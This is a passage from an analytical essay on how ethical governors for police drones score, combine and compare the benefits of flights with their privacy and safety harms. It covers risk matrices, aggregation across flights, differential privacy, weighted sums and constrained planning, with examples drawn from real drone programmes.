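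Response times improved even for calls that received no drone, which the university attributes to the lighter workload for patrol officers. If drones also speed up the calls in the comparison group, the gap between the groups understates the programme's overall effect. A planned study in San Francisco, described in *Trial Phoenix* (Coles, 2026), could address this by comparing calls with a drone, calls without one in the same district, and similar calls in a separate control district. The control district should show how long people would have waited without the programme. The study's main outcomes are waiting time, response time and how the police dealt with the call, so it will measure only the benefit.

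#### Results

Faster arrival is a benefit only if it changes the outcome, and there is little evidence that it does. *Drone as First Responder Policy Review & Recommendations* (Maftah, 2026), from the UC Berkeley Criminal Law & Justice Center, assessed the Berkeley police department's case for buying drones. The city's Police Accountability Board had requested the review. Maftah accepted that drones arrive three to five minutes faster, but found no peer-reviewed study showing that they cause crime to fall and no independent audit of their cost. Only single incidents supported the claim that drones reduce the use of force.

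The same review shows how, without a comparison group, an improvement can be mistaken for the benefit of drones. After San Francisco's police began using drones, results improved by 10 percentage points for the kinds of crime in which they used them most, but by 67.3 points for the comparison group. Taken at face value, the difference of −57.3 points would mean that drones made crimes much harder to solve. More likely, the two groups of crimes were too different to compare, so the figures don't show whether drones help or hinder solving crimes.

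The Montgomery County results do allow a rough estimate of one benefit. If 19.5% of 652 deployments needed no officer, the drones replaced about 127 trips. If each trip would have taken an officer 30 minutes, the average flight saved 0.195 × 30 ≈ 6 minutes of patrol time, before subtracting the drone pilot's time. The remaining 525 flights may have helped the officers who attended, for instance by showing them where an armed suspect was, but the published figures don't show how often this happened or whether it made anyone safer.

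An average also hides large differences between calls. The county sends drones to burglaries, assaults, missing-person cases and reports of suspicious circumstances. The value model gives a benefit of 5 both to a flight that provides an early view of an assault and to one that identifies a suspicious stranger as a neighbour who has lost his keys. The first could save a life, while the second saves an officer a short trip and may film a dozen gardens on the way.

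## What happens when scores are multiplied and added up

A model has to combine its scores, first within one flight and then over many flights and many people. A mistake in combining them can reverse a decision even if every score is right.

Multiplying a probability by a severity is sound when both are measurable quantities. Suppose the footage from a police flight has a 1-in-1,000 chance of leaking, and a leak would cost the force $50,000 in compensation. The expected cost is $50 a flight, so over 10,000 flights the force could expect to pay about $500,000. The multiplication works because people can tell whether a leak has happened and can check the probability against records, and because dollars are equal units with a zero that means no cost.

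Ethical scores rarely meet these conditions. The value model combines different kinds of violation and scores their severity without a unit. The 0.46 it reports as the probability for the manhunt is a total of penalty points, and it is hard to say what record of past flights would show that it is wrong.

Multiplying severity by probability requires a severity scale with a meaningful zero as well as equal units. Suppose flight A has a 0.5 probability of a violation with severity 2, and flight B has a 0.2 probability of one with severity 6. The products are 1.0 and 1.2, so B is worse. Adding 10 to both severities leaves the gap between them unchanged, but the products become 6.0 and 3.2, so A is now worse. The ranking therefore depends on where the zero is placed, which is arbitrary on a scale such as Celsius.

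### Relabelling the scale

Most severity scores are only ranks. Krisper (2021) points out in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* that nobody would multiply the words "high risk" and "moderate impact", yet multiplying them seems plausible once numbers replace the words.

The Turin map multiplies three such ranks, for the category of data, the probability of bad consequences and their impact. A pharmacy scores 4 × 2 × 2 = 16. An invented place where a drone would collect only ordinary data, but where harm is likely and may be irreversible, scores 1 × 3 × 4 = 12. The table shows what happens if the designer changes only the labels of the four impact levels, or adds the ranks instead of multiplying them.

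| Method | Pharmacy | Invented place | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply, impact levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 | 1 × 3 × 4 = 12 | Pharmacy |
| Multiply, impact levels labelled 1, 10, 100, 1,000 | 4 × 2 × 10 = 80 | 1 × 3 × 1,000 = 3,000 | Invented place |
| Add the original ranks | 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 | 1 + 3 + 4 = 8 | Neither |

Both sets of labels put the impacts in the same order, and the second set isn't obviously less reasonable. Under the first set, four level 1 impacts, which are annoyances that people easily get over, are as bad as one irreversible harm. The two places switch order once level 4 is more than 8/3 (about 2.7) times as bad as level 2, and the scale contains no information about that ratio.

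Ranks alone settle some comparisons. If one place scores at least as high as another on all three factors and higher on one, it is worse under any labels. Without the zero for no personal data, the Turin scales allow 48 combinations of scores, which make 1,128 pairs. In 552 of those pairs (49%), one combination is worse under any labels. For every other pair, changing the labels can reverse which combination is worse.

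Adding ranks can be correct if each step on a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by the same factor, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the quantities themselves. Krisper describes a car-safety method that adds ranks for severity, exposure and controllability in this way. The UK's National Risk Register also uses multiples. Each of its likelihood categories covers a range five times as high as the one below, according to *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021), although the register's 2017 edition numbered its axes 1, 2, 3 and so on. An event in category 4 is therefore about 25 times as likely as one in category 2, but anyone who multiplied by the labels would treat it as twice as likely. The paper reports two online experiments with 2,699 participants in total, and in the second, labels of 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 helped people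 compare risks.

The direction of the numbering can change which hazard ranks as worse. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) describes a review of 30 papers that promote risk scoring. The review found rankings to be arbitrary because some users give the worst risks the highest numbers and others the lowest. Suppose two hazards are scored on two five-point scales where 5 is worst. The first scores 5 and 1, for a product of 5, and the second scores 2 and 3, for a product of 6, so the second ranks as worse. If the scales are reversed so that 1 is worst, the products become 1 × 5 = 5 and 4 × 3 = 12. A lower product now means a worse hazard, so the first ranks as worse.

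### Risk matrices and their defenders

Many organisations avoid the multiplication by using a risk matrix, a table with bands of frequency on one axis, bands of severity on the other, and a rating such as low, medium or high in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. They can give very different risks the same rating, or give the smaller of two risks the higher rating. Cox concluded that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, because choosing at random would lead to better decisions.

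For example, suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with a dividing line at 0.5. A hazard below both lines rates low, and a hazard above only one rates medium. Suppose also that every hazard's frequency is 0.75 minus its severity, and that its risk is frequency times severity. A hazard with a frequency and severity of 0.375 rates low, and its risk is about 0.14. A hazard with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 rates medium, but its risk is only 0.065. Among these hazards, every medium one is a smaller risk than every low one, so a manager who dealt with the medium hazards first would always be putting the smaller risks first.

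Drone hazards plausibly follow the same pattern, since a police drone films passers-by on almost every flight and someone undressing hardly ever.

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's warning on twelve infections that can spread through donated blood. The more severe infections were much rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The low rating covered risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range. The matrix didn't reverse the order of any real low and medium risks, and reversals appeared only when the researchers added four hypothetical hazards that fitted the trend. The researchers had also assigned the severities themselves, in powers of ten from 10 to 100,000, so the "true" risks in the test partly depend on that choice. They recommend keeping the matrix as one input to a decision, not the sole basis for it.

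In *What's right with risk matrices?*, the risk consultant Julian Talbot (2017) defends the method more strongly, arguing that a matrix prompts discussion, which is sometimes more useful than the rating, and focuses attention on the highest risks. Talbot accepts Cox's conclusions but says that the examples come from badly designed matrices and that hardly anyone uses one with only four cells.

Better matrix design helps. Krisper repeats an example from Cox and colleagues that uses a 20-cell matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. The matrix counts both as frequent, so it rates the small leak medium and the large one high, even though the small leak spills 840 ounces, or 52.5 pounds, over a week. If each band covered a tenfold range, the small leak would be almost three bands higher on frequency and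 only about two lower on severity, and adding the bands would rank the two leaks correctly.

The defence is weaker for an ethical governor, because there is no discussion when software checks a flight. The governor turns the rating directly into permission or refusal, the use that Vatanpour and colleagues warn against. A matrix could still serve as a coarse screen if the governor blocked the worst combinations, allowed the mildest and passed everything in between to a person.

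### Adding up flights

The problem in the fuel leak example also arises with frequent short flights. An international risk standard quoted by Vatanpour and colleagues states that matrix ratings "cannot be aggregated", so no particular number of low risks amounts to a medium one. A governor meant to detect a build-up of surveillance therefore needs a quantity it can add, such as person-hours of exposure.

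Take an invented district with 2,000 residents, all of them in view whenever a drone is up:

One 40-minute search: 2,000 × 40/60 ≈ 1,333 person-hours

A patrol for 8 hours a day over 30 days: 2,000 × 8 × 30 = 480,000 person-hours

The patrol causes 360 times as much exposure as the search. But a police force could fly it as 360 separate 40-minute flights, twelve a day, each causing the same 1,333 person-hours of exposure as the search. Any limit on single flights would then either allow both the search and the whole patrol or stop both.

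Comparing each flight's expected violation with its benefit doesn't necessarily solve this, because benefits add up too. Suppose each flight has a benefit of 5 and an expected violation of 4, in the same units. If both add up, 360 flights have a benefit of 1,800 and an expected violation of 1,440, so the programme passes just as each flight does. The total can fail only if benefits grow more slowly than the number of flights or harm grows faster. Benefits probably do grow more slowly, since the twelfth patrol of the day is unlikely to find as much as the first.

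Harm can grow faster because someone can link the recordings and work out people's habits. Karp (2026) reports in *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?* that drones record along their whole flight path and that some carry number-plate readers. Flock Safety, a supplier of police drones, feeds its plate readings into a database that connects more than 4,800 law enforcement agencies.

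A set of *n* recordings contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could match. If every pair adds 0.01 to the harm in the invented programme, the total is:

harm = 4*n* + 0.01 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

For 360 flights this comes to 1,440 + 646 = 2,086, which exceeds the benefit of 1,800. A governor that checked each flight alone would compare 4 with 5 and approve all 360. If it also counted the links between a new flight and the earlier ones, it would refuse every flight from the 102nd onwards.

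This version of the governor makes deletion rules important. Flock says it keeps data for 30 days unless a customer requires otherwise, while Minnesota law requires police to delete drone video within seven days unless it belongs to an active investigation. At twelve flights a day, seven days of footage means 84 earlier recordings, so a new flight would have a harm score of 4 + 0.84 = 4.84 and could go ahead, however long the programme had been running. With 30 days of footage, the score would reach 7.6. The pair formula is a guess at how harm grows, and it probably overstates the harm of long programmes, because another hundred sightings may add very little once the police know someone's routine.

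### Where police drones fly

Real drone programmes now fly often enough for accumulation to matter. Los Angeles police deployed drones more than 3,000 times in 2025 and at least 39 times on one day in April 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drones join LAPD helicopters in city skies for standoffs, chases — and surveillance* (2026). In San Francisco, surveillance flights rose from dozens a month in mid-2024 to more than 600 in February 2026, mainly over three neighbourhoods, according to flight logs analysed in *A look at SFPD's new drone program* (Melendez and Myers, 2026). AH Datalytics' *Law Enforcement Drone Flight Log* collects the flights that 182 US agencies have chosen to publish. In September 2026 it had 294,652 flights totalling 76,412 hours, an average of about 16 minutes each.

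The most detailed analysis of exposure covers Chula Vista, California, where WIRED mapped nearly 10,000 police drone flights from July 2021 to September 2023. Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times* (2024) reports that the average flight passed over 13 census blocks and potentially exposed about 4,700 residents to the camera. That makes about 47 million potential exposures in 27 months, counting a person once for every flight that may have exposed them.

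Converting these figures to person-hours also requires an assumption about how long each resident is in view. If all 4,700 residents are in view for the whole 16-minute flight, the exposure is about 1,250 person-hours. If the drone films only the block directly below and spends the same time over each block, each resident is in view for little more than a minute and the total is about 96 person-hours. Real flights probably fall in between, because a drone can film sideways and usually stays longest at its destination.

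Exposure was also uneven. Drones spent ten times as long above a typical block on Chula Vista's working-class, largely immigrant west side as above one on the east side, and flew over one block of flats more than 300 times. Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024), summarising the same investigation, reports that the cameras capture poorer residents far more often than wealthier ones. The police attributed the gap to the number of emergency calls from each area, and WIRED's analysis largely confirmed this. But about one flight in ten had no stated purpose and no matching call.

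A similar pattern appeared in Grand Rapids, Michigan. The Rapidian, a local news site, reviewed nearly 250 police flights and found that they were disproportionately over neighbourhoods with many Hispanic, Black and low-income residents, although the flights followed the department's policy. Checking flights against a policy one at a time can't reveal this imbalance, because it exists only across the set of flights.

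The emergency calls explain the imbalance, but that doesn't mean it is fair. A resident who has called the police may want the drone, but the neighbours below its route haven't asked for it. However, support for the programme in Chula Vista was strongest among the lower-income residents most likely to live under its flights. One man in the block with more than 300 overflights said the drones made him feel safer, particularly after the police used one to look for a stranger who had tried to take his child.

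### Sum, maximum and average

A model that covers many people has to combine their exposures into one result, and its designer may not notice that the method of combining them involves a moral choice. *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems* (Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam, 2024) makes this point about tests of AI systems. Two tests may have the same total expected harm but distribute it very differently among the people involved.

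Here are three invented ways to run a drone programme for a month. In the first, a drone hovers over one housing estate, filming 100 of a district's 2,000 residents for 50 hours each and the rest not at all. In the second, it moves around and films all 2,000 for 3 hours each. The third is the same as the second, but the drone also films 8,000 people in the suburbs for half an hour each.

| Programme | Sum (person-hours) | Maximum (hours) | Average (hours) |
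|---|---|---|---|
| One estate | 5,000 | 50 | 2.5 |
| Whole district | 6,000 | 3 | 3.0 |
| District and suburbs | 10,000 | 3 | 1.0 |

Minimising the sum means hovering over the estate, because 50 hours for each of its 100 residents adds up to less than 3 hours for everyone in the district. Minimising the maximum protects those residents, but the maximum depends only on the most exposed person, so filming another 8,000 people does not change it. Minimising the average leads to the largest of the three programmes, because including the suburban residents lowers the average from 3 hours to 1, although nobody in the district is filmed any less.

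Averages are especially easy to manipulate in this way, because a police force could lower its average by including outlying areas that its drones rarely visit. In Chula Vista, a city-wide average would not accurately describe either the west side or the east side.

The models for a single flight have the same weaknesses on a smaller scale. The Turin map uses the highest value among nearby cells. Li's route planner adds up exposure instead, so it will choose a route with a long stretch beside one house if that slightly reduces exposure for several others.

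One compromise is to square each person's hours before adding them, which gives 250,000 for the estate, 18,000 for the district and 20,000 for the district with the suburbs. Squaring gives extra weight to heavy exposure, which fits the idea that linked recordings do more harm, and it still counts the people in the suburbs. But the square is as arbitrary as the labels on an impact scale, and cubing the hours would favour the estate's residents even more. Publishing both the sum and the maximum avoids having to choose, but only if a person reads both.

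### Differential privacy

Accumulated privacy loss does have exact arithmetic in one setting, the release of statistics about people. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced differential privacy for this purpose in 2006. It applies to a procedure *A* that takes a set of data, adds some randomness and releases a result. The procedure is ε-differentially private if, for any two sets of data *D* and *D′* that differ in one person's data, and any set *S* of possible results,

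Pr[*A*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*A*(*D′*) ∈ *S*]

The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much the result can depend on any one person's data. If ε is 0.1, including that data can make any result at most *e*^0.1 ≈ 1.11 times as likely as without it.

Suppose a city publishes a daily count of the people its drones saw in a park. One person can change the count by at most 1. The city can meet the guarantee by adding random noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε, which is 10 here. The published count is then wrong by 10 people on average.

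The privacy losses from separate releases add up. After 30 daily counts with an ε of 0.1 each, the total is at most 3, and *e*³ is about 20. Someone who began with even odds that the woman was a daily visitor could therefore reach odds of at most 20 to 1, or about 95%, even if they knew everything about the other visitors. A city that found this too high could set a total budget of 1 and stop after ten releases, or add more noise to each one.

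Epsilon limits what a release reveals about whether one person's data are in it, but it doesn't measure how bad the disclosure would be. A value of 1 gives the same bound for visits to a playground and visits to an abortion clinic. Epsilon also doesn't prevent conclusions about groups. If the counts show that the park fills up after Friday prayers at the mosque next door, readers may infer something about a woman who attends the mosque, even if no drone counted her.

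Flying over people is different because the police see them before anyone publishes anything. An officer can watch the woman live even if the daily count is thoroughly protected. Her discomfort, or her decision to stay at home, doesn't depend on the noise in a table published the next day.

Adding the noise to the police's own display would defeat the purpose of a search. Suppose software reports whether a suspect is on a roof, with an ε of 1 for his presence, and misses him 10% of the time when he is there. Under differential privacy, it can report an empty roof at most *e* × 10% ≈ 27% of the time when he isn't there, so it would have to raise a false alarm in at least 73% of those cases. A useful search has to depend heavily on where one particular person is, and differential privacy prevents that.

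### Ranges, sensitivity tests and budgets

A running total with a limit is still useful for drones, but a governor first needs better inputs than single ranks. Krisper recommends estimating a range for each quantity and then drawing values from those ranges many times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The results show how often the harm exceeds any given level.

Suppose a flight will have between 40 and 100 residents in view at home, and the chance that the footage identifies any one of them is between 0.05 and 0.20. The limit is an expected 10 identified residents. Multiplying the midpoints gives 70 × 0.125 = 8.75, so a governor that used only the midpoints would approve the flight. But if every value in each range is equally likely and the two quantities are independent, there is a 34% chance that the expected number exceeds the limit. The governor could refuse the flight, or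 ask an officer to find out how many people are at home.

The 34% depends on those assumptions about the ranges, and a simulation can give a false impression of precision as easily as a score can. It also can't account for a factor the designer forgot, such as time, which the value model leaves out. Krisper concedes that missing factors are a problem for quantitative methods too.

A sensitivity test measures how far an input has to move before the decision changes. It should cover the labels and the method of combination as well as the scores. For the pharmacy and the invented place, such a test would show that their order depends on whether irreversible harm is more than 2.7 times as bad as harm at level 2. People can form a view about that comparison, but not about the numbers 16 and 12. In related advice on industrial safety, the information-services company Wolters Kluwer says that time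 spent debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 would be better spent mapping possible accidents and checking the controls against them.

Neither method limits a programme of flights. To do that, a city could give each area a monthly budget of drone-hours and have the governor subtract every flight from it. If the budget were 20 hours, to take an invented figure, police could carry out thirty 40-minute searches in an area, but a patrol of 8 hours a day would use up the allowance on the third day. CLJC, the law centre that published Maftah's review, raised a similar idea in a presentation in Berkeley, California, when it criticised a draft police policy for having no cap on deployments per census tract.

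The budget has to be set for each area, because a limit on each drone or police force would allow several of them to watch the same street in turn. It would also need a reserve for emergencies, or a month of looking for stolen cars could leave none of the budget for finding a missing child. A cap for each area limits the privacy loss in any one place, but limiting the total would take a second cap for the whole city.

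If every area had the same cap on drone-hours, Chula Vista's west side would reach it first because more emergency calls come from there. The first caller to go without a drone would probably live in one of the neighbourhoods where support for the programme was strongest.

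## Rules for comparing benefit with violation

A governor with estimates of benefit and harm still needs a rule for turning them into a decision. The value model rejects a flight if the expected violation exceeds the benefit. Other rules use the same kinds of estimate but can lead to the opposite decision.

### Weighted sums

Gupta and colleagues give a general formula for weighing several harms against a benefit. They wrote it for teams choosing how to test a machine-learning system, where a test teaches the team something but may harm the people involved. The utility *u* of an option *a* is:

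*u(a) = E[gain] − Σⱼ wⱼ × E[harmⱼ] − E[cost]*

*E* means expected value, each *j* is a kind of harm, such as injury or lost privacy, and *wⱼ* is its weight. The cost covers money, labour and time. For a drone, the gain would be the social benefit of the flight. The team calculates *u* for every option and picks the option with the highest value.

Calculating utility allows options to be compared, which is an advantage over the value model, which checks one mission at a time. With its scores sorted into groups, the manhunt has a safety harm of 1.28 and a privacy harm of 1.5. With both weights at 1, its utility is 5 − 1.28 − 1.5 = 2.22. Borrowing a fully tested drone would reduce the safety harm to 8 × 0.08 = 0.64 and raise the utility to 2.86, minus the cost of borrowing. The police should therefore borrow the drone if that costs less than the 0.64 gain in utility. Learned Hand's test makes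 the same comparison.

A designer who gives privacy a weight of 2 and safety a weight of 1 will accept up to two points of safety harm to avoid one point of privacy harm. This rate stays the same whether the flight films one home or a thousand. The weights also set no upper limit on harm, so a large enough benefit justifies any loss of privacy. Each weight depends on the scale used, so a designer who changes the privacy scale from 0–3 to 0–12 must divide the privacy weight by four to keep the same decisions.

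Gupta and colleagues suggest that weights can represent a team's priorities or the requirements of regulators. Using weights for priorities is reasonable, but a weight is a poor substitute for a legal prohibition, because an operator with a high enough benefit score could still break the law. Gupta and colleagues also leave out interactions between harms for simplicity. If filming is concentrated in one neighbourhood, the formula adds a privacy harm to a fairness harm, even if the two together are worse than their sum.

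Small changes to a weight can have large effects. Suppose a drone can take a 10-minute route that films five homes or a 12-minute route that films none. If each home filmed counts as 0.39 extra minutes, the first route totals 11.95 minutes and the drone takes it. At 0.41, the total is 12.05 and the drone takes the second. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, give this unpredictability as one reason to keep ethics out of the objective. Their other reason is that adding ethics to the objective hides a conversion between incommensurable things.

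### Limits that rise with urgency

A governor can instead compare the risk with a limit that depends on how urgent the mission is:

*allow the flight if risk ≤ T(urgency)*

The Turin map works this way, with a limit of 5 for an ordinary delivery and 30 for an emergency one. The value model also uses a limit, the benefit score, but it treats benefit and harm as amounts of the same thing. Setting the Turin limits doesn't require assuming that an emergency delivery does six times as much good as an ordinary one.

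Cawthorne and Devos (2020), in *Capability caution in UAV design*, describe a related approach from the philosophy of engineering called satisficing with moral obligations. A designer decides what level is good enough, makes sure it meets moral requirements, and accepts any option that reaches it. The right level may depend on context. For example, the minimum environmental standard might differ between a society of scarcity and one of abundance. An emergency is arguably another context, although Cawthorne and Devos don't apply the idea to individual flights.

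Satisficing gives no reason to do better than the limit. The Turin planner, for example, ignores the scores of the cells it may fly through. A governor could correct this weakness by choosing the least risky route that still gets the drone there in time.

Urgency is also easy to exaggerate. An operator that classifies its own missions can raise a delivery's limit from 5 to 30 by calling it an emergency. Requiring the operator to give the number of an open emergency call would help, and the limit should drop again when the call closes. Even in a genuine emergency, the drone may be useless. If its battery is too low to reach the area where a child is missing, the search is still urgent, so the rule would let the drone fly.

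### Ranked principles

Designers who can rank harms but not score them can use an ethical policy. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, define this as a finite set of principles ranked by how unethical it is to violate each one, with ties allowed. If a principle is in force, the system treats causing or allowing a violation as unethical.

The definition comes from the 2016 work by Dennis and colleagues on uncrewed aircraft. Its four principles protected people, animals, the aircraft itself and property, in that order of gravity. In one scenario the aircraft had to make an emergency landing and had up to four places to do so:

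| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | Property |
| Field with overhead power lines | Property |
| Field containing people | People |

The aircraft chooses the plan with the fewest and least serious violations of ethical principles, so it lands in the empty field if it can. It lands among people only if it has no other site. Dennis and colleagues used model checking to test this choice for every combination of available sites.

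The policy needs very little information and always selects a plan, even when every plan is bad. But it records only whether a plan violates a principle. It ranks the road and the power lines equally, although damage to power lines could leave a town without electricity. Both landings only risk damaging property, but the policy counts that risk as a violation, whatever its probability.

The number of violations and their gravity can also conflict. Suppose one landing would injure a sheep, and another would damage both the aircraft and a fence. A designer who compares the number of violations first would choose the landing that injures the sheep, while one who compares gravity first would choose the landing that damages the aircraft and the fence. If gravity always comes first, no amount of property damage can outweigh an injury to one animal.

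Nallur objects that this method assumes a single foreseen context and only one applicable plan. The criticism about context is fair, because somebody has to label each plan beforehand with the principles it violates. The criticism about plans seems wrong, since the landing scenario compares up to four.

Model checking also can't show that the ranking is good. In another project, Dennis and Fisher's group proved that a robot violated Asimov's third law, which requires it to protect itself, only when every other available plan violated the first or second. They point out that the proof doesn't show whether people affected by the robot would agree with the laws.

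Asking those people to approve the rules may not be enough either. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that had to get people out of a fire at night. It used the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that permits some harmful side effects but forbids using harm as a means to a good result. The designers gave people's safety a value of +10 and the lights a value of −1 for using electricity. The total was +9, but the system didn't evacuate the home because people needed the lights to see their way out, which made a harm the means to their safety. The developers couldn't agree on a solution at first, but now favour treating electricity use as a later consequence of the lights being on.

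A drone with this rule might refuse the manhunt for a similar reason. The police find the suspect partly by scanning other people's flats and ruling them out, so the intrusion on the neighbours is a means to the arrest. The rule would be more likely to allow a delivery flight that happens to film a garden, because the filming is a side effect.

### Constraints on a whole plan

A drone in flight makes a series of decisions, and each one affects what it can do next. Engineers often model this as a Markov decision process. The model lists the possible states of the system, the actions available in each state, the probability that an action leads to each next state, and the reward for getting there. A policy tells the system which action to take in every state. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a limit *τ* on some expected cost:

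*maximise expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ τ*

Svegliato and colleagues use a more general version, in which the system maximises the value of its policy on condition that the policy satisfies a moral principle. They work out three such principles, each a simplified version of an ethical theory:

- **Forbidden states** (divine command theory): the policy must have zero probability of entering any state on a list.
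- **Duties** (prima facie duties): neglecting a duty carries a penalty, and the expected total penalty must not exceed *τ*.
- **Examples** (virtue ethics): the policy may take an action only if a moral exemplar took the same action in the same state.

To find the best policy, the computer solves for the expected number of times the system takes each action in each state. The total reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, and so is the total penalty for neglected duties. The moral principle therefore adds one linear inequality to a linear programme, which standard software can solve.

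Planning ahead has a clear advantage over checking actions one by one. Svegliato and colleagues call ethical governors myopic because they consider only the immediate action. Such a governor might let a drone fly into a courtyard where every way out passes somebody's balcony. A planner with a constraint on exposure would enter the courtyard only if the exposure on the way out was within the limit.

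#### The price of compliance

Svegliato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated self-driving car. Pedestrian traffic on each road was light with a probability of 0.8 and heavy otherwise, and the car could drive 10 mph below the speed limit, at it or 10 mph above it. Its reward depended on travel time. The "price of morality" is the value the car loses by complying, here as a percentage of the value of the best policy without any ethical rule:

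| Rule for the car | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never exceed the speed limit | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Also slow down in heavy pedestrian traffic | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Total penalty of at most 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Total penalty of at most 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Total penalty of at most 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Copy cautious drivers who also avoid highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

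The car without ethical rules speeds all the way, so obeying the speed limit accounts for much of this price. The last row is more informative because it shows that the cost of a rule can depend heavily on the map. Avoiding highways, the school and the college nearly doubles the cost of the second trip but adds little to the third.

In a user study, seven experts in planning and robotics programmed the car to meet a set of moral requirements, once by editing its rewards and once by setting a constraint. With the constraint, every policy was optimal and met the requirements. With edited rewards, most policies made the car drive either too fast, which broke the requirements, or more slowly than necessary. The constraint also took less time to program, an average of 24 minutes compared with 45.

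However, the task favoured the constraint because one requirement was already a limit. It allowed the car a certain kind of fast driving "at most once in expectation", which the experts could enter almost directly. If the requirement had been that each violation is as bad as a 30-second delay, editing the rewards would probably have been easier.

#### How constraints fail

A constraint may rule out every plan. To forbid a state, the model must keep the probability of reaching it at exactly zero, so if a gust of wind has a one-in-a-million chance of pushing the drone over a garden, every flight nearby is forbidden. When this happens, Svegliato and colleagues advise developers to reconsider the moral implications, and perhaps to change the model or the ethical rules if that is safe. A drone that hasn't taken off can stay on the ground, but one already in the air has to land somewhere, so it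 needs a fallback such as the ranking of Dennis and colleagues.

Limits on expected penalties allow rare disasters. An expected total of one violation per flight can mean one violation on every flight, or a hundred violations on one flight in a hundred.

The calculation also discounts the future, which is standard in this type of planning but unsuitable for surveillance. Suppose each minute of filming carries a penalty of 1, and each minute counts 1% less than the one before. A 40-minute search then has a total penalty of about 33, and an 8-hour patrol about 99. The patrol is twelve times as long, but its penalty is only three times as large, and the penalty would never exceed 100 even if the patrol never ended. A designer who wants to limit surveillance should add up privacy penalties without discounting them.

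A constraint also has to specify whose interests count. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein extend the method by adding a "moral community", a concept from moral philosophy. A drone's designer would have to decide whether this community includes only the people on the approved route or also people the camera happens to catch from a distance.

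### Undominated options

One option dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. A planner can discard every dominated option and let a person choose among the rest, without any weights or limits.

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Biparty Multiobjective UAV Path Planning*, apply this to city drones with two separate decision-makers. An efficiency department wants short paths, low energy use, few changes of height and accurate hovering positions. A safety department wants to reduce deaths, property damage and noise. In their simplified example, each department scores five routes on two objectives, and lower numbers are better:

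| Route | Efficiency scores | Safety scores | Undominated for |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | Both |
| X2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | Both |
| X3 | 3, 1 | 3, 3 | Efficiency only |
| X4 | 3, 3 | 1, 3 | Safety only |
| X5 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | Neither |

If one planner combines all four scores, it keeps X1 to X4. But the safety department would reject X3, because X2 is better on both of that department's objectives, and the efficiency department would reject X4 for the same reason. That leaves only X1 and X2 for the two departments to discuss.

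Chen and colleagues compared search algorithms on six simulated planning problems. They measured the share of the range of possible outcomes that each algorithm's routes improved on, averaged over the two departments. The best algorithm designed for two decision-makers scored between 0.19 and 0.21, compared with 0.08 to 0.12 for a standard one. By the model's own scores, the algorithm for two decision-makers finds more routes that suit both departments, though no real department judged them.

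Neither department has privacy among its objectives. If a privacy office joined them with a single objective, such as minimizing the number of people filmed, its only undominated routes would be those with the lowest score, so it would reject every route but the most private one. The police would probably reject that route as too slow, leaving no route that all the departments accept. To avoid this, the office would need at least two conflicting objectives, or the departments would have to accept routes that are close to the best.

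Adding objectives makes the list of remaining routes longer. If the objectives were independent, one random route would beat another on both of two objectives a quarter of the time, but on all seven objectives in this model only once in 128 times. A planner with many objectives therefore discards very few routes and leaves most of the choosing to the person.

The list can include good compromises that a weighted sum would never choose. Suppose route A takes 1 minute and films 10 homes, route B takes 6 minutes and films 6, and route C takes 10 minutes and films 1. None dominates another. But A and C average 5.5 minutes and 5.5 homes, which is better than B on both counts, so either A or C has a lower total than B whatever the weights. A person might still prefer B, because it avoids both the longest flight and the most intrusive one.

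### The three missions

The table below shows the rules applied to the manhunt, the patrol and the hobbyist's flight. The patrol uses an ordinary camera for 8 hours a day over 30 days, in 40-minute flights. The safety scores include the penalty for restricted airspace. The limits and the ranking are invented for the comparison.

| | Manhunt | Patrol | Hobbyist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per flight | 5 | 5 | 1 |
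| Safety harm per flight | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.38 |
| Privacy harm per flight | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **Value model** | allowed | allowed | refused |
| **Weighted sum, privacy weight 1** | allowed | allowed | refused |
| **Weighted sum, privacy weight 3** | refused | allowed | refused |
| **Privacy limit of 0.5, or 2 if urgent** | allowed | refused | refused |
| **Ranking: harm to people, then privacy** | allowed | unclear | refused |
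| **Constraint: 2,000 person-hours a month, no restricted airspace** | allowed | cut to 1 hour | refused |
| **Undominated options** | a person decides | a person decides | a person decides |

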